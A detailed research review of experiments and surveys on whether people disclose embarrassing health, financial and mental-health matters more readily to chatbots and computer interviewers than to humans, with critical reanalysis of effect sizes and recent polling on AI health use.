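*Reflecting on Connecting*, a meta-analysis in the Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication, found that people disclosed more about themselves face to face than when communicating with other people online. This suggests that hidden faces and voices don't by themselves explain why people open up to a computer, since typing to another person hides them too. The size of the difference depended on how researchers measured disclosure, whether they ran a survey or an experiment, and whether people communicated by text or video.

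Surveys that compare people's online and offline conversations differ from the studies of computer forms in two ways. An online conversation still has a person at the other end, who can disapprove, reply coldly or repeat what they are told to someone else. Also, a research interviewer is usually a stranger with a list of questions, whereas in everyday life people often confide face to face in someone they have chosen and trust. These surveys may therefore reflect differences in whom people talk to.

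The finding is a reason not to attribute a chatbot user's openness entirely to the screen. A man who messages his sister about his debts still has to face her opinion of him. He may talk more freely to a chatbot because he believes no person is listening, but the theory of missing cues does not separate the effect of that belief from the effect of not seeing a face.

### An experiment with a virtual interviewer

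In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) designed an experiment to separate the mere presence of another person in the room from the mere belief that someone is observing and judging one's answers at that moment. Older methods of asking sensitive questions combine the two in different ways.

| Method | Is a person in the room? | Does the respondent believe someone is judging the answers now? |
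|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face interview | Yes | Yes |
| Interview in which the respondent writes the answer and seals it in an envelope | Yes | No |
| Interview by computer with a person elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Form completed alone | No | No |

A form completed alone removes both pressures, but it also removes *rapport*, the feeling of connection that can encourage people to talk. The team hoped an animated interviewer could provide some rapport without a human audience. Their program, SimSensei, appeared on screen as a woman who spoke, nodded and smiled. She began with easy questions, such as where the participant came from, then asked about symptoms like poor sleep. She ended with cheerful questions, such as what the participant was proud of. If someone mentioned a difficulty, she might say, "I'm sorry to hear that."

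The researchers recruited 239 adults through the advertising site Craigslist. They told some that the interviewer was a computer program and others that she was "like a puppet", controlled by a colleague in another room who could see and hear the participants. In each group, a hidden operator really did choose what the interviewer said and when for some participants, while the program ran by itself for the others. The researchers could therefore distinguish the effect of believing in a human operator from the effect of having one.

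They then dropped 21 sessions in which the operator had found out what the participant believed, along with everyone who gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the interviewer. This left 154 people, which implies that 64, more than a quarter of those recruited, gave the wrong answer. These exclusions make the result less secure, because random assignment makes groups comparable and dropping people for what they believed afterwards can make the groups differ again. After nine technical failures and eleven incomplete questionnaires, 134 people remained in the main analysis.

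Participants who believed they had talked to a computer scored an average of 16.54 on a questionnaire about fear of negative evaluation during the interview, compared with 18.61 for those who believed a human was operating it. Whether a human was actually operating it made no detectable difference to their fear, even though the automatic version made more errors and participants found it less usable.

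The paper gives the effect of belief on fear as *d* = 0.75, which would be close to large. Its own statistics imply about half that. The test result was *F*(1, 130) = 4.90, where *F* compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, and 130 reflects the number of participants. For two groups of roughly equal size, the conversion is:

*d* ≈ 2 × √(*F* ÷ 130) = 2 × √(4.90 ÷ 130) ≈ 0.39

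Calculating the effect size from the averages gives almost the same result. The averages differ by 2.07 points, and their standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 5.4, so the effect size is 2.07 ÷ 5.4, or about 0.38. The same method reproduces the two effect sizes that the paper gives for usability, so 0.75 is most likely a misprint or a calculation error. Believing that no human was involved therefore seems to have reduced fear by a small to medium amount.

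It also lowered scores for impression management, though the effect was barely statistically significant. That questionnaire, completed after the interview, measured how favourably people described themselves in general, not what they had told the interviewer. Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of disclosure, but some participants' remarks suggest an effect on it. One who believed people were listening said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

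Another report, apparently of the same experiment, comes closer to measuring behaviour. According to its abstract, as quoted by the news site the Daily Dot, people who believed they were talking to a computer showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. An article from the University of Southern California (USC), where the team worked, went further, saying that people were "more honest about their symptoms". Establishing that would require checking the symptoms against another source.

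It is also unclear what the participants were reacting to. Those who heard about the puppet learned both that a human was choosing the replies and that a stranger was watching them on a screen, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. If being watched was the main problem, people might have been just as uncomfortable with an automatic interviewer while a stranger watched live.

*Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) studied disclosure among 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. Five were later excluded because of technical failures. Each soldier answered the same three questions about symptoms of post-traumatic stress on an official form that went into their military record, on a confidential computer checklist and in conversation with a virtual interviewer. Soldiers reported more symptoms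 to the interviewer than on the official form or the checklist. A second, larger sample showed a similar difference, but it fell short of statistical significance.

Lucas and colleagues attribute the advantage over the confidential checklist to rapport, since both methods kept answers out of the military record. Another possible reason is that the soldiers always completed the checklist before they met the interviewer, so they had already had time to think about the questions. The interviewer also worded the questions slightly differently and asked them during a conversation about the soldiers' lives, which may have brought more to mind than a yes-or-no box. Testing the effect of rapport would require the same conversation with a friendly and an unfriendly interviewer.

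### From forms and scripted interviews to chatbots that reply

The finding most likely to carry over to chatbots is that people are less guarded when they believe no human is listening. They were less guarded than in face-to-face interviews, and the virtual interviewer changed participants' feelings in a similar way even though she had a face and a voice. The effect depends on that belief, which participants did not have when they were told that a person was operating the interviewer.

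The benefit may also depend on anonymity. Gnambs and Kaspar excluded surveys that could identify respondents, because earlier research had indicated that computers had an advantage over paper only in anonymous surveys. People who log in to a chatbot with their own name and email address are not anonymous, though they may feel that they are.

The results are harder to extend to what people volunteer, because these studies show how people answer once someone else has raised the subject. A drug survey asks everyone about cocaine, and SimSensei asked everyone about sleep. A chatbot usually waits for the user to raise a subject, so a gambler can still leave out the betting.

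A form also doesn't react to what people write on it. SimSensei did react, but only with prepared remarks that were sympathetic or neutral, so participants had little reason to feel criticised. A modern chatbot can criticise the gambler's plan. If it does, some of the embarrassment may return mid-conversation, and he may start choosing his words more carefully.

Most of these studies also involved a single session, whereas people may return to a chatbot for months. Gratch and colleagues mention a 2013 dissertation by Laura Vardoulakis in which patients used a health-tracking system over time. Patients who used a virtual human increasingly gave answers that made them look good, while those who used a text-based system did so less over time. This is only one dissertation, but it suggests that people's initial openness may not last with a chatbot that has a face.

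Clinical computer interviews had a further advantage that a chatbot may lack, because the answers went to staff who could act on them. Hospitals and blood banks introduced these interviews to find out what patients and donors would not say aloud. A patient who admitted to suicidal thoughts in one was in effect telling the clinic, but if he types the same words to a chatbot at home, perhaps nobody else will know.

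## Experiments on choosing and confiding in AI advisers

In the earlier studies, researchers decided whether the soldiers and volunteers answered a person or a machine. In more recent experiments, people choose between a human adviser and a machine. The best-supported finding is that they are more likely to choose the machine when the problem is embarrassing than when it isn't, though in some experiments the majority still want a human even for an embarrassing problem. The evidence that people then tell the machine more is weaker. One team found that a chatbot seemed more judgmental than a professional who said exactly the same things.

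### The same debt with two causes

Vereckey describes three experiments in which Sussman and Yang tested their idea of a trade-off between competence and judgment. In the first, 965 people imagined a problem such as a large credit card debt. Some read that unavoidable medical bills had caused it, and others that they had spent the money frivolously. Participants then said whether they would rather explain the problem to a human or an AI, and rated how embarrassed they would feel. Most people chose the human when they were not to blame, but the preference reversed when the cause was embarrassing.

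This is a better test than comparing two different problems, because the debt is the same in both versions. Someone who would ask an AI about a rash and a doctor about chest pain may think the rash is less serious. But varying the cause of the debt changes more than how embarrassed people feel. A person who has overspent may also expect a human adviser to lecture him, or may think he needs a budget more than an expert.

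In the second experiment, the researchers gave 744 people scenarios that varied in how embarrassing they were, and used independent experts' ratings to vary how competent each adviser appeared. People chose the AI if the problem was embarrassing enough, such as being caught exaggerating their qualifications. They also chose it if it seemed competent enough, even when they had little to be ashamed of.

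When the human and AI advisers seemed about equally competent and the problem was not embarrassing, most people preferred a human and would pay more for one. They may have expected more support from a human, or they may not have believed the description of the AI.

The University of Kansas' *Study finds people prefer AI chatbots when discussing embarrassing health info* describes an experiment that tried to separate the feeling of embarrassment from the health topic being discussed. Researchers showed 100 people film clips chosen to make them embarrassed, angry or neither. Each person then discussed COVID-19 vaccines with a chatbot or a researcher. Embarrassed people said they preferred chatbots for vaccine information, whereas angry people preferred humans. This suggests that embarrassment affects which adviser people prefer even when it has nothing to do with the question. But the embarrassing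 clips were erotic scenes, and the researchers tracked people's eyes and faces while they watched, so the embarrassed participants may just have wanted to get away from the staff.

### Fewer justifications to an AI

In So's third experiment, people described an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own to a human or an AI adviser. The researchers gave them an incentive to be honest and paid them more for disclosing more. Two independent reviewers scored how directly each person admitted the cause of the embarrassment, how much detail they gave, and whether they tried to justify their behaviour. People offered justifications to the human 33% of the time and to the AI 15% of the time.

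These results do not establish that people are more candid with an AI, because Vereckey gives figures only for justifications, and directness and detail would be better measures of candour. The extra payment may also have hidden a difference in detail, because it gave both groups a reason to write more. About two-thirds of the people who wrote to a human did not justify themselves either, and writing to an AI raised that share by 18 percentage points.

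Whether the missing justifications are a loss depends on what people would have said. The gambler might tell a human, "I owe £9,000, but I'd nearly won it all back in March." Leaving out the second half for the AI makes his account shorter and less misleading. But he might have said, "I owe £9,000, and it started when I lost my job." That also makes him look better, but an adviser needs to know that he has lost his income. A reviewer could count both as justifications, so the lower figure may mean that people left out excuses, useful background, or some of each.

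The lower figure doesn't show that people reflected less, either, since someone can think hard about a mistake without defending it. Another of So's studies, with Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross, suggests that explaining yourself achieves little on its own. It tested ways of correcting people's mistaken beliefs about money. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* reports that an ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as a text box in which people reflected on why they held the belief. A chatbot designed to challenge the belief had a much larger effect. People were not confessing anything in that study, so it only loosely supports the idea that they learn more from an adviser's disagreement than from embarrassment.

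An experimenter could test whether people are more candid or less reflective with an AI by comparing what they say about their finances with their bank statements, then asking them a week later what they had decided to do.

### A chatbot that seemed more judgmental than a professional

*Judgmental Bot* (Raimi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite of what its researchers expected. They had also thought people would be more willing to approach an AI "because they might think that they would not be judged", as Sezgin Ayabakan, one of the team, told Temple University.

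In four experiments, each with between 290 and 1,105 participants, people watched videos of a patient talking to an agent that screened for mental health problems. The researchers told some participants that the agent was an AI and others that it was a human professional, and kept everything else the same. In all four experiments, participants saw the agent as more judgmental when they were told it was an AI, which made them less willing to use the service, disclose information to it or follow its recommendations.

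The team then held 41 in-depth interviews to find out why. Interviewees used "judgmental" to mean that the chatbot rushed to a conclusion without properly understanding the problem. They thought it lacked the human experience to understand patients emotionally or make them feel heard.

Raimi and colleagues' participants thought the chatbot would reach a verdict without understanding, whereas the gambler is afraid that his sister will understand exactly what he did and think less of him. The same person could expect both less contempt and less understanding from a machine, and would then answer differently depending on which kind of judgment the researcher meant.

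The setting may also have made the chatbot look worse. Screening ends in a conclusion about the patient, so a hasty verdict is an obvious worry. The chatbot was compared with a mental health professional, whose job includes not condemning patients. It might have done better in a comparison with a parent or an employer.

### Medical problems

In an experiment published in 2023, British researchers asked a nationally representative sample of 402 adults to imagine having two sets of symptoms. One set came from a condition the researchers classed as embarrassing, such as irritable bowel syndrome or low libido, and the other from a stigmatised condition, such as diabetes or HIV. For each set, people said whether they would first consult a doctor or a medical chatbot.

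In the study, most people chose the doctor over the chatbot for each of the eight conditions. Each person made two choices. About 66% chose the doctor both times, 12% chose the chatbot both times, and the rest chose one of each, so the chatbot received roughly 23% of all choices.

People expected consulting a doctor to be more embarrassing and stressful than consulting a chatbot, but they also expected the doctor to be more accurate, reassuring, trustworthy and confidential. The expectation about confidentiality counts against the theory that people assume machines are discreet. Embarrassment mattered most for low libido and pain during sex. More people chose the chatbot for these than for irritable bowel syndrome or psoriasis, though doctors were still the more common choice.

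Those who preferred the chatbot said it would encourage them to seek advice earlier. This could be very valuable, but they were predicting their own behaviour, and intentions to seek help are a poor guide to what people do.

An experiment from 2020 suggests why doctors stayed ahead. People found chatbots more acceptable for more stigmatised conditions and less acceptable for more severe ones. Severity had a much larger effect, accounting for about 39% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained, compared with about 6% for stigma. (The published summary gives 0.65 for stigma, but its own test statistic implies 0.065, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place.) Shame and severity often rise together. Someone who owes £90,000 may be more ashamed than someone who owes £900, but also needs a qualified adviser more.

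### Buying embarrassing products

Shoppers in experiments have shown a much stronger preference for machines. *Consumers prefer dealing with chatbots over humans when buying 'embarrassing' products online* (Roddel, 2025) reports that Jianna Jin of the University of Notre Dame, with Jesse Walker and Rebecca Walker Reczek of Ohio State University, ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. In one, people imagined buying medicine from an online pharmacy with either a human pharmacist or a chatbot. Jin writes in The Conversation's *Why shoppers prefer chatbots for embarrassing purchases* (2025) that more than 80% of people buying diarrhoea medicine preferred the shop with an obviously nonhuman chatbot, compared with 9% of those buying hay fever medicine.

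Customers who already know which pills to buy give up little expertise by choosing the chatbot over a pharmacist, but people who need a diagnosis give up much more. This difference probably explains much of the gap between these shoppers and the British patients. Participants could also easily have guessed what the researchers were looking for, because they had to choose between two kinds of assistant for an embarrassing product.

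Holthöwer and van Doorn (2022), in *Robots do not judge*, gave people a real choice to act on. They showed 98 students either three embarrassing products, such as haemorrhoid cream and a chlamydia test, or three ordinary ones, such as hand cream. Students in the first group then had to collect a free sample of the most embarrassing product, and those in the second a sample of the least embarrassing. They could go to a room with either a robot or a human assistant, and expected to have to say which product they had come for. Of the students collecting the embarrassing product, 75% chose the robot, compared with 32% of those collecting the ordinary one. The sample was small and the stakes were low.

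The same researchers also advertised online chats about body fat to 11,815 Facebook users. When the advertisement mentioned preventing obesity, 1.26% of views led to a click if the adviser was a robot and 0.74% if the adviser was human. When the advertisement was about fitness, the figures were 0.93% and 0.73%. If a quarter of the users saw each version once, the obesity advertisements would have received about 37 clicks for the robot and 22 for the human. With so few clicks, chance could easily explain why the gap was smaller for fitness. People may also click on a robot out of curiosity.

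In another experiment, 407 people imagined collecting antibiotics from a pharmacy staffed by a human or by Pepper, a robot with a simple face and arms. They rated from 1 to 7 how judged they felt and how likely they were to buy the medicine there.

| Medicine and question | Robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually transmitted disease: felt judged | 2.77 | 4.10 |
| Sexually transmitted disease: likely to buy | 5.48 | 5.15 |
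| Ear infection: felt judged | 2.21 | 2.10 |
| Ear infection: likely to buy | 5.24 | 5.94 |

The robot made people with the embarrassing prescription feel much less judged, but raised their intention to buy by only a third of a point. Most people with an infection will presumably collect their antibiotics even if they are embarrassed. A machine may therefore spare people a lot of discomfort without changing their behavior much, at least when they badly need what they came for. Someone who can put off asking for help for months, like the gambler, may respond more strongly to a machine.

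### Humanlike chatbots

In another of Jin's experiments, 1,500 people imagined buying diarrhoea pills online with help from one of three assistants. They were most willing to ask an obviously mechanical chatbot, less willing to ask one with a name and a profile photo, and least willing to ask a human. Jin told Roddel that shoppers who are unsure whether a chatbot is a person "err on the side of caution" and treat it as one.

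Holthöwer and van Doorn found a similar effect with robots. People shopping for the embarrassing antibiotics felt more judged by a lifelike robot than by a mechanical one (2.87 against 2.34) and were less likely to buy from it (5.15 against 5.56). The test was weak, though, because participants saw the lifelike robot as only slightly more humanlike than the mechanical one.

*The Effect of Anticipated Embarrassment on the Preference for Using Chatbots* (Sengupta, Chatterjee and Parker, 2021) seems at first to contradict these findings, because embarrassment made people less willing to use chatbots. In one experiment, 398 people imagined looking for information on a website with either a search bar or a virtual assistant called Emma. For a question about preventing sexually transmitted diseases, they rated their likelihood of using the search bar at 6.32 out of 9 and of using Emma at 5.21.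 For a question about assembling furniture, the ratings were much closer, at 6.99 and 6.64.

In a smaller experiment on flatulence with 89 people, those who expected more embarrassment were less likely to ask Emma, but only if they had low self-esteem. The statistical evidence for this was borderline, but if the result holds, some of the people most sensitive to judgment would avoid even a chatbot. Lagnajita Chatterjee, one of the researchers, said in Worcester State University's *When AI Chatbots Are a Little too Personal* that the team had expected people to feel safe with a machine, but nine studies had consistently found the opposite.

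These findings don't conflict with Jin's, because Sengupta's participants could avoid Emma by using a search bar or browsing the website themselves, not by turning to a human. The experiments together suggest that embarrassed people like a search bar best, then an obviously mechanical chatbot, then a humanlike one, and a human least. The gambler might prefer a search engine to a chatbot and a chatbot to a debt adviser. This affects how much displacement to expect, because some people who take shameful questions to a chatbot may otherwise have typed them into a search engine and still told no one.

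Researchers disagree about which human quality causes the embarrassment. Jin's early poster *Conversations with Machines* (2021) attributed people's lower embarrassment with chatbots to the belief that chatbots are less able to feel emotions. *Service robots, agency and embarrassing service encounters* attributed it to a perceived lack of *agency*, which includes the ability to make moral or social judgments, and found that emotion did not explain it. The two explanations lead to different predictions for current chatbots. A chatbot that reasons well, gives its opinion of the gambler's conduct and denies having feelings should embarrass him if the agency explanation is right, but not if the emotion explanation is.

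### What people tell a chatbot

People who choose a chatbot can still hide things from it. In an experiment by Jin's team, a match agent on a dating app asked participants sensitive questions, for example about their body shape. They disclosed more when the agent was clearly a chatbot than when it was human. Sengupta and colleagues cite another study in which people were more willing to give details such as bank account numbers to a machine-like financial chatbot than to a humanlike one.

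A smaller experiment seems to show the reverse. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes how 22 people each talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. People wrote more to Sam and found that conversation more comforting, although most suspected that both were bots. But they rated D12 as slightly friendlier and expressed stronger emotions to it.

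The study had only 22 participants, so a larger one could easily produce a different result. It also concerned a different kind of disclosure, because the chatbots asked about everyday matters such as work, social life and goals, which few people have reason to hide. The researchers measured disclosure by counting words, and a man could write Sam 300 words about his job without mentioning his betting.

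The kind of question may explain the conflict. In an online experiment with 179 people, participants were more willing to answer embarrassing questions, such as those about recent sexual activity, from a medical chatbot than from a doctor. They were more willing to answer ordinary questions about themselves and their health from a human. People may disclose more to a human by default but hold back on subjects they could be judged for. However, a survey of 148 German adults found no difference in how much they would conceal from a doctor and from a chatbot.

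In *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics*, Chiang, Laban and colleagues (2025) reanalysed three laboratory experiments, with 26, 27 and 61 participants, to compare what people talked about with different listeners. Each participant answered questions from a human, a small humanoid robot and a voice assistant. A hidden operator made the machines follow a fixed script. Software sorted the answers into themes, such as family relationships or physical fitness. No theme was significantly more common with one listener than with another.

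That is less surprising than it sounds, because the listeners chose the subjects, and someone whom a robot asks about family will mostly talk about family. The groups were also so small that real differences could have gone undetected. In the first experiment, 24 answers were about poor feedback from lecturers. Judging by the percentages, 10 went to the human, 11 to the voice assistant and 3 to the robot, but even this difference was not statistically significant. Chiang and colleagues also point out that people tend to share less with machines than with humans in a single session, but tell a robot more when they keep returning to it. One-session experiments could therefore understate how much regular users reveal.

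*Self-Disclosure and AI Conversational Agents in Healthcare Contexts* (2025), a conference paper, combined 21 quantitative studies in a meta-analysis to identify what leads people to disclose to health chatbots and how disclosing affects them. Its abstract doesn't report an average effect or whether people tell an AI more than they tell a human.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments offered people different alternatives to the machine and asked them to do different things.

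| Experiment | What people did | Alternative to the machine | Effect of embarrassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| So's first experiment (Vereckey) | Imagined a debt and chose an adviser | Human adviser | Made the machine more popular |
| Jin's pharmacy experiment (The Conversation) | Imagined a purchase and chose a shop | Human pharmacist | Made the machine much more popular |
| Holthöwer and van Doorn's laboratory experiment | Collected a real product | Human assistant | Made the machine more popular |
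| British medical experiment | Imagined symptoms and chose whom to consult | Doctor | Helped the machine for sexual symptoms, but doctors stayed ahead |
| Sengupta and colleagues | Imagined a search and rated a chatbot | Search bar or browsing | Made the machine less popular |
| Raimi and colleagues | Watched a conversation and rated the agent | Mental health professional | Not tested |

Embarrassment made people more inclined to turn to a machine rather than a human in every experiment in the table that tested this, although in the medical experiment the effect was limited to certain symptoms. This consistency makes the shift the best-supported finding. It appeared for debts as well as haemorrhoid cream, and in one experiment in which people had to act on their choice. Raimi and colleagues do not contradict it, because they changed only the agent's label and did not compare an embarrassing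 problem with an ordinary one. Their result does count against the broader claim that people see machines as nonjudgmental.

Their participants were also watching someone else's conversation. An observer has no secret of his own to disclose, so he may notice whether the agent seems to understand the patient but think little about the relief of not facing a human. A patient might care more about that relief, but these videos can't show whether it would matter more to him than being understood.

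Most of the choices were also imaginary, and people may misjudge how embarrassed they would be. Reassuringly, the students who collected real products showed the same preference as those who only imagined doing so. But collecting a cream takes a minute, whereas the gambler would have to admit something that could end his marriage. He might prefer the machine more strongly than the students did, or he might think his problem too serious to trust to it.

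The way researchers measure a preference also affects how strong it looks. Suppose 80 people in 100 like the chatbot very slightly better than the pharmacist and 20 like it very slightly less. The chatbot would win a forced choice by 80 to 20, but the average ratings on a seven-point scale would barely differ. Jin's 80% and the difference of a third of a point in the pharmacy experiment may therefore reflect preferences of similar strength.

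Many participants saw only a picture or description of a chatbot, or followed a script. Several of these studies also predate current models or began before people had much experience with them. In 2023, health professionals preferred ChatGPT's written answers to doctors' in 78.6% of 585 evaluations, so the British patients might choose differently today.

However, better answers may not solve the problem Raimi and colleagues found. Their chatbot used the same words as the professional, but people still thought it understood less. That impression came from their beliefs about machines, so it may change only as they gain experience with chatbots that seem to understand them.

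## Surveys of who turns to AI, why, and who else knows

In surveys, people who have taken real problems to an AI cite speed as a reason far more often than embarrassment, though embarrassment seems to matter more for emotional support than for medical information. There is less survey evidence about who else knows. The most quoted figure is that nearly two-thirds of young users had not mentioned the chatbot to anyone, but many of them may have told someone about the problem itself.

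### Reasons for asking AI about health

In late 2025, Gallup and the organisation West Health polled American adults and found that about a quarter had used an AI tool for health information or advice in the previous 30 days. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) reports that about seven in ten of these users wanted quick answers and about four in ten wanted help outside business hours. Smaller groups did not want to pay for a visit (27%), said a provider had ignored or dismissed them in the past (21%), or were too embarrassed to talk to a person (18%).

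People could give several reasons, so the 18% includes some who also wanted a fast or free answer. The man with the gambling debts, typing at one in the morning, could have given almost every reason. Being dismissed by a doctor is also a form of social friction, though it is a bad experience rather than a fear of judgment. Between 21% and 39% of users gave at least one of these two reasons, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

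Most users (84%) still saw a provider, but someone can see a doctor about a sore knee and ask only the chatbot about impotence.

Two other American polls found that a larger share of people who use AI for health had a motive like embarrassment. The health research organisation KFF (2026) surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March 2026, and 36% of those who used AI for health said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults from June 2026. In that survey, 18% said they used chatbots for health information they were uncomfortable talking about. Unlike Gallup's figure, this is a share of all adults. Since 34% of adults used chatbots for health, it amounts to about 53% of users.

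The table gives all three polls as shares of people who use AI for health.

| Poll | Embarrassment or something close to it | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup (Swenson and Sanders) | 18% were too embarrassed to talk to a person | 27% did not want to pay for a visit | About 70% wanted quick answers |
| KFF, major reasons only | 36% felt more comfortable looking things up privately | 19% could not afford to see a provider | 65% wanted quick information or support |
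| Pew (Kikuchi and colleagues) | About 53% wanted information they were uncomfortable talking about | About 65% wanted it at little or no cost | About 82% wanted it quickly |

Differences in question wording probably explain most of the gap between 18% and 53%. Pew's figure includes anyone who has ever asked a chatbot even one awkward question, even if they mostly ask about lab results. KFF's includes people who like privacy for its own sake. Gallup's wording is the closest to fear of negative evaluation, but some people will not admit to embarrassment.

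Both the use of AI for health and the reasons for it vary with age and income. In the Pew survey, 44% of adults under 30 used AI for health, compared with 17% of those aged 65 or over, and 48% of people with high incomes did so, compared with 28% of those with low incomes. AI is therefore not mainly a fallback for people who can't afford a doctor. But KFF found that 32% of users with household incomes under $40,000 gave the cost of a provider as a major reason, compared with 19% of all users. Among users under 30, 38% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 or over. KFF's sample included only 458 users, so its subgroup figures are rough. Uninsured adults were also more likely to have asked AI for mental health advice in the past year, at 30% compared with 14% of insured adults.

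### Trust and privacy

Many people use AI for health without thinking it especially accurate. In an earlier Pew survey, conducted in October 2025 and reported by Healthcare Dive, only 18% rated chatbots as extremely or very accurate, while nearly half called them very convenient. Gallup found recent users split almost evenly between trusting the accuracy of AI health advice, distrusting it and doing neither. Users in KFF's survey seem more confident, since 69% of those who had asked about physical health trusted AI "a great deal" or "a fair amount". However, "a fair amount" doesn't require much trust, and some of the Gallup users who neither trusted nor distrusted the advice might have chosen that answer.

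KFF also found that 77% of adults worried about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, and that 41% of users had uploaded some of their own, such as test results or doctors' notes. The two percentages describe different groups, so they don't by themselves show that people ignore their worries. Among users who had uploaded something, 65% were concerned about privacy, but only a quarter were very concerned.

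In KFF's survey, 28% of users said they turned to AI because their test results had arrived before they could discuss them with a provider. Some people may fear a doctor's opinion more than a data leak, but uploading a cholesterol reading reveals little that would be embarrassing to tell a doctor. The worry about privacy is also reasonable. Swenson and Sanders mention that in the summer of 2025, people found private ChatGPT conversations on a public website. The users had not realised that search engines could find them.

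### Reasons for seeking emotional support from AI

People who want comfort or someone to talk to may have stronger social reasons for choosing a machine. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) describes a survey of 202 people with suicidal thoughts or other mental health concerns. They were more likely to turn to AI to protect themselves in their relationships than because they lacked access to help. Many had people who would have supported them. One participant, who was in therapy, used AI during panic attacks to avoid burdening others. Another expected friends to want "usefulness as payment" for their support.

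Both people were avoiding guilt and obligation, and neither said that others would think less of them. These motives are also social friction, but a question about embarrassment alone would miss them. Higher-risk participants reported benefits from AI similar to those of other participants but greater drawbacks, so the people with the strongest reasons to avoid burdening a friend may not be the ones a chatbot serves best.

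Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbots to Confidants*, surveyed 4,641 people in six European countries and the United States in November 2025. Those who had used AI for emotional support rated their agreement with statements about its benefits from 1 to 5. Round-the-clock availability scored 4.26, low cost 4.12, and being able to express feelings without fear of judgment 4.10. The 0.02 gap between the last two is too small to mean anything. People agreed with all three statements, but someone can appreciate a benefit that had nothing to do with why they started using AI for support.

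Users in this survey tended to be aged 25 to 44, well educated and married or living with a partner, and they rated their social standing higher than non-users did. They were not mainly isolated or poor. About half used AI to manage stress, and 18% used it for companionship to ease loneliness. On average, 29% of respondents were users, but the figure was 59% in Britain and about 20% in France, Germany and the Netherlands. The researchers counted "personal reflection" as emotional support, and 45% of users said they were experimenting out of curiosity, so many were probably not looking for help with a serious problem.

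### Shame and the Ash app

Stamatis and colleagues, two of whom work for Ash's developer, had both survey answers and the app's usage records, so they could compare what users said about Ash with how often they used it. Of the 395 users who wrote comments, 74 mentioned shame or stigma as a barrier to therapy, 69 mentioned access and 96 mentioned cost.

| Barrier the user mentioned | Difference in how helpful the user thought Ash could be (scale of 1 to 5) | Difference in number of sessions |
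|---|---|---|
| Shame or stigma | +0.45 | 20% fewer, possibly by chance |
| Access | +0.31 | 64% more |
| Cost | +0.13, possibly by chance | 70% more |

People who mentioned shame rated Ash almost half a point higher than people who did not (*B* = 0.45), after adjusting for age, gender, the other barriers and how comfortable they felt discussing mental health. Shame explained about 3% of the variation in ratings, so ratings differed mostly for other reasons.

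The link appeared only among people who had been in therapy (0.62 points, compared with 0.03 among those who had not). If shame kept people out of therapy and sent them to a chatbot, the link should be at least as strong among people who never went. Stamatis and colleagues suggest that some people still feel ashamed after starting therapy, and therefore value a listener who can't judge them.

The method may also explain the difference. Only about 100 users had never been in therapy, and the plausible range for them ran from −0.37 to 0.47, so shame could matter as much to them as to everyone else. The researchers asked these users why they had never seen a professional, but invited the others to share any further thoughts about professionals they had seen. People in the second group had to bring up shame unprompted, and those who did may have felt it more strongly or had worse therapists.

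The session counts suggest that people used Ash most heavily when they lacked an alternative. Someone who is ashamed might need it only for the one subject he can't raise elsewhere. But more than a fifth of the sample had no recorded sessions, perhaps because the researchers had to match survey answers to usage records by email address. The 395 people in the sample were also existing users who chose to write comments, out of 1,261 who completed the survey.

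### How much embarrassment matters beside cost and convenience

For medical information, embarrassment seems to be a secondary reason. Speed ranked far ahead of it in all three American polls. Cost also ranked ahead in two of them, and the exception, KFF, asked about privacy in general and counted only people who couldn't afford a provider. For emotional support, embarrassment may matter about as much as cost, and social friction as a whole may matter more, although the best evidence for that comes from 202 people with mental health concerns. In the Ash study, shame was linked to liking the chatbot, and cost was linked to using it often.

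These are people's own explanations, and none of the surveys shows what they would have done without AI. A secondary reason can still be important for oversight. Someone who asks a chatbot at midnight because the surgery is closed may be willing to tell the doctor the same thing later, but someone who was too embarrassed to speak probably won't. By Gallup's figures, the second group includes 4 or 5 in every 100 American adults in a single month.

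### What "told nobody" means

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. Of these, 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of those users had told no one. The 63.3% is based on only about 190 people, so the true figure could easily be seven points higher or lower.

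KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) adds that 28% of users had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or doctor. The reported percentages add up to more than 100, so at least 8% had told both. The 84% who hadn't told a trusted adult may be the most relevant group for oversight, since a friend usually has less power to act.

However, the researchers asked whether people had told anyone about the chatbot, not whether they had told anyone about the problem. Suppose one 16-year-old has told her mother that she can't sleep for worrying about exams, but not that she also asks ChatGPT about it. Another is cutting herself and has told only a chatbot. Both count among the 63.3%, but the first girl's mother can already help her.

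Many users probably resemble the first girl. Young people who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had nearly twice the odds of using a chatbot for advice (an odds ratio of 1.89), and they had not hidden everything. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* gives a similar example from first-year psychology students in Belgium. Of 42 chatbot users who were or had been in psychological treatment, 35 had not told their therapist about the chatbot, though all 42 had taken some problem to a professional. Half of the 42 had finished treatment, perhaps before they first used a chatbot, in which case they had nothing to tell.

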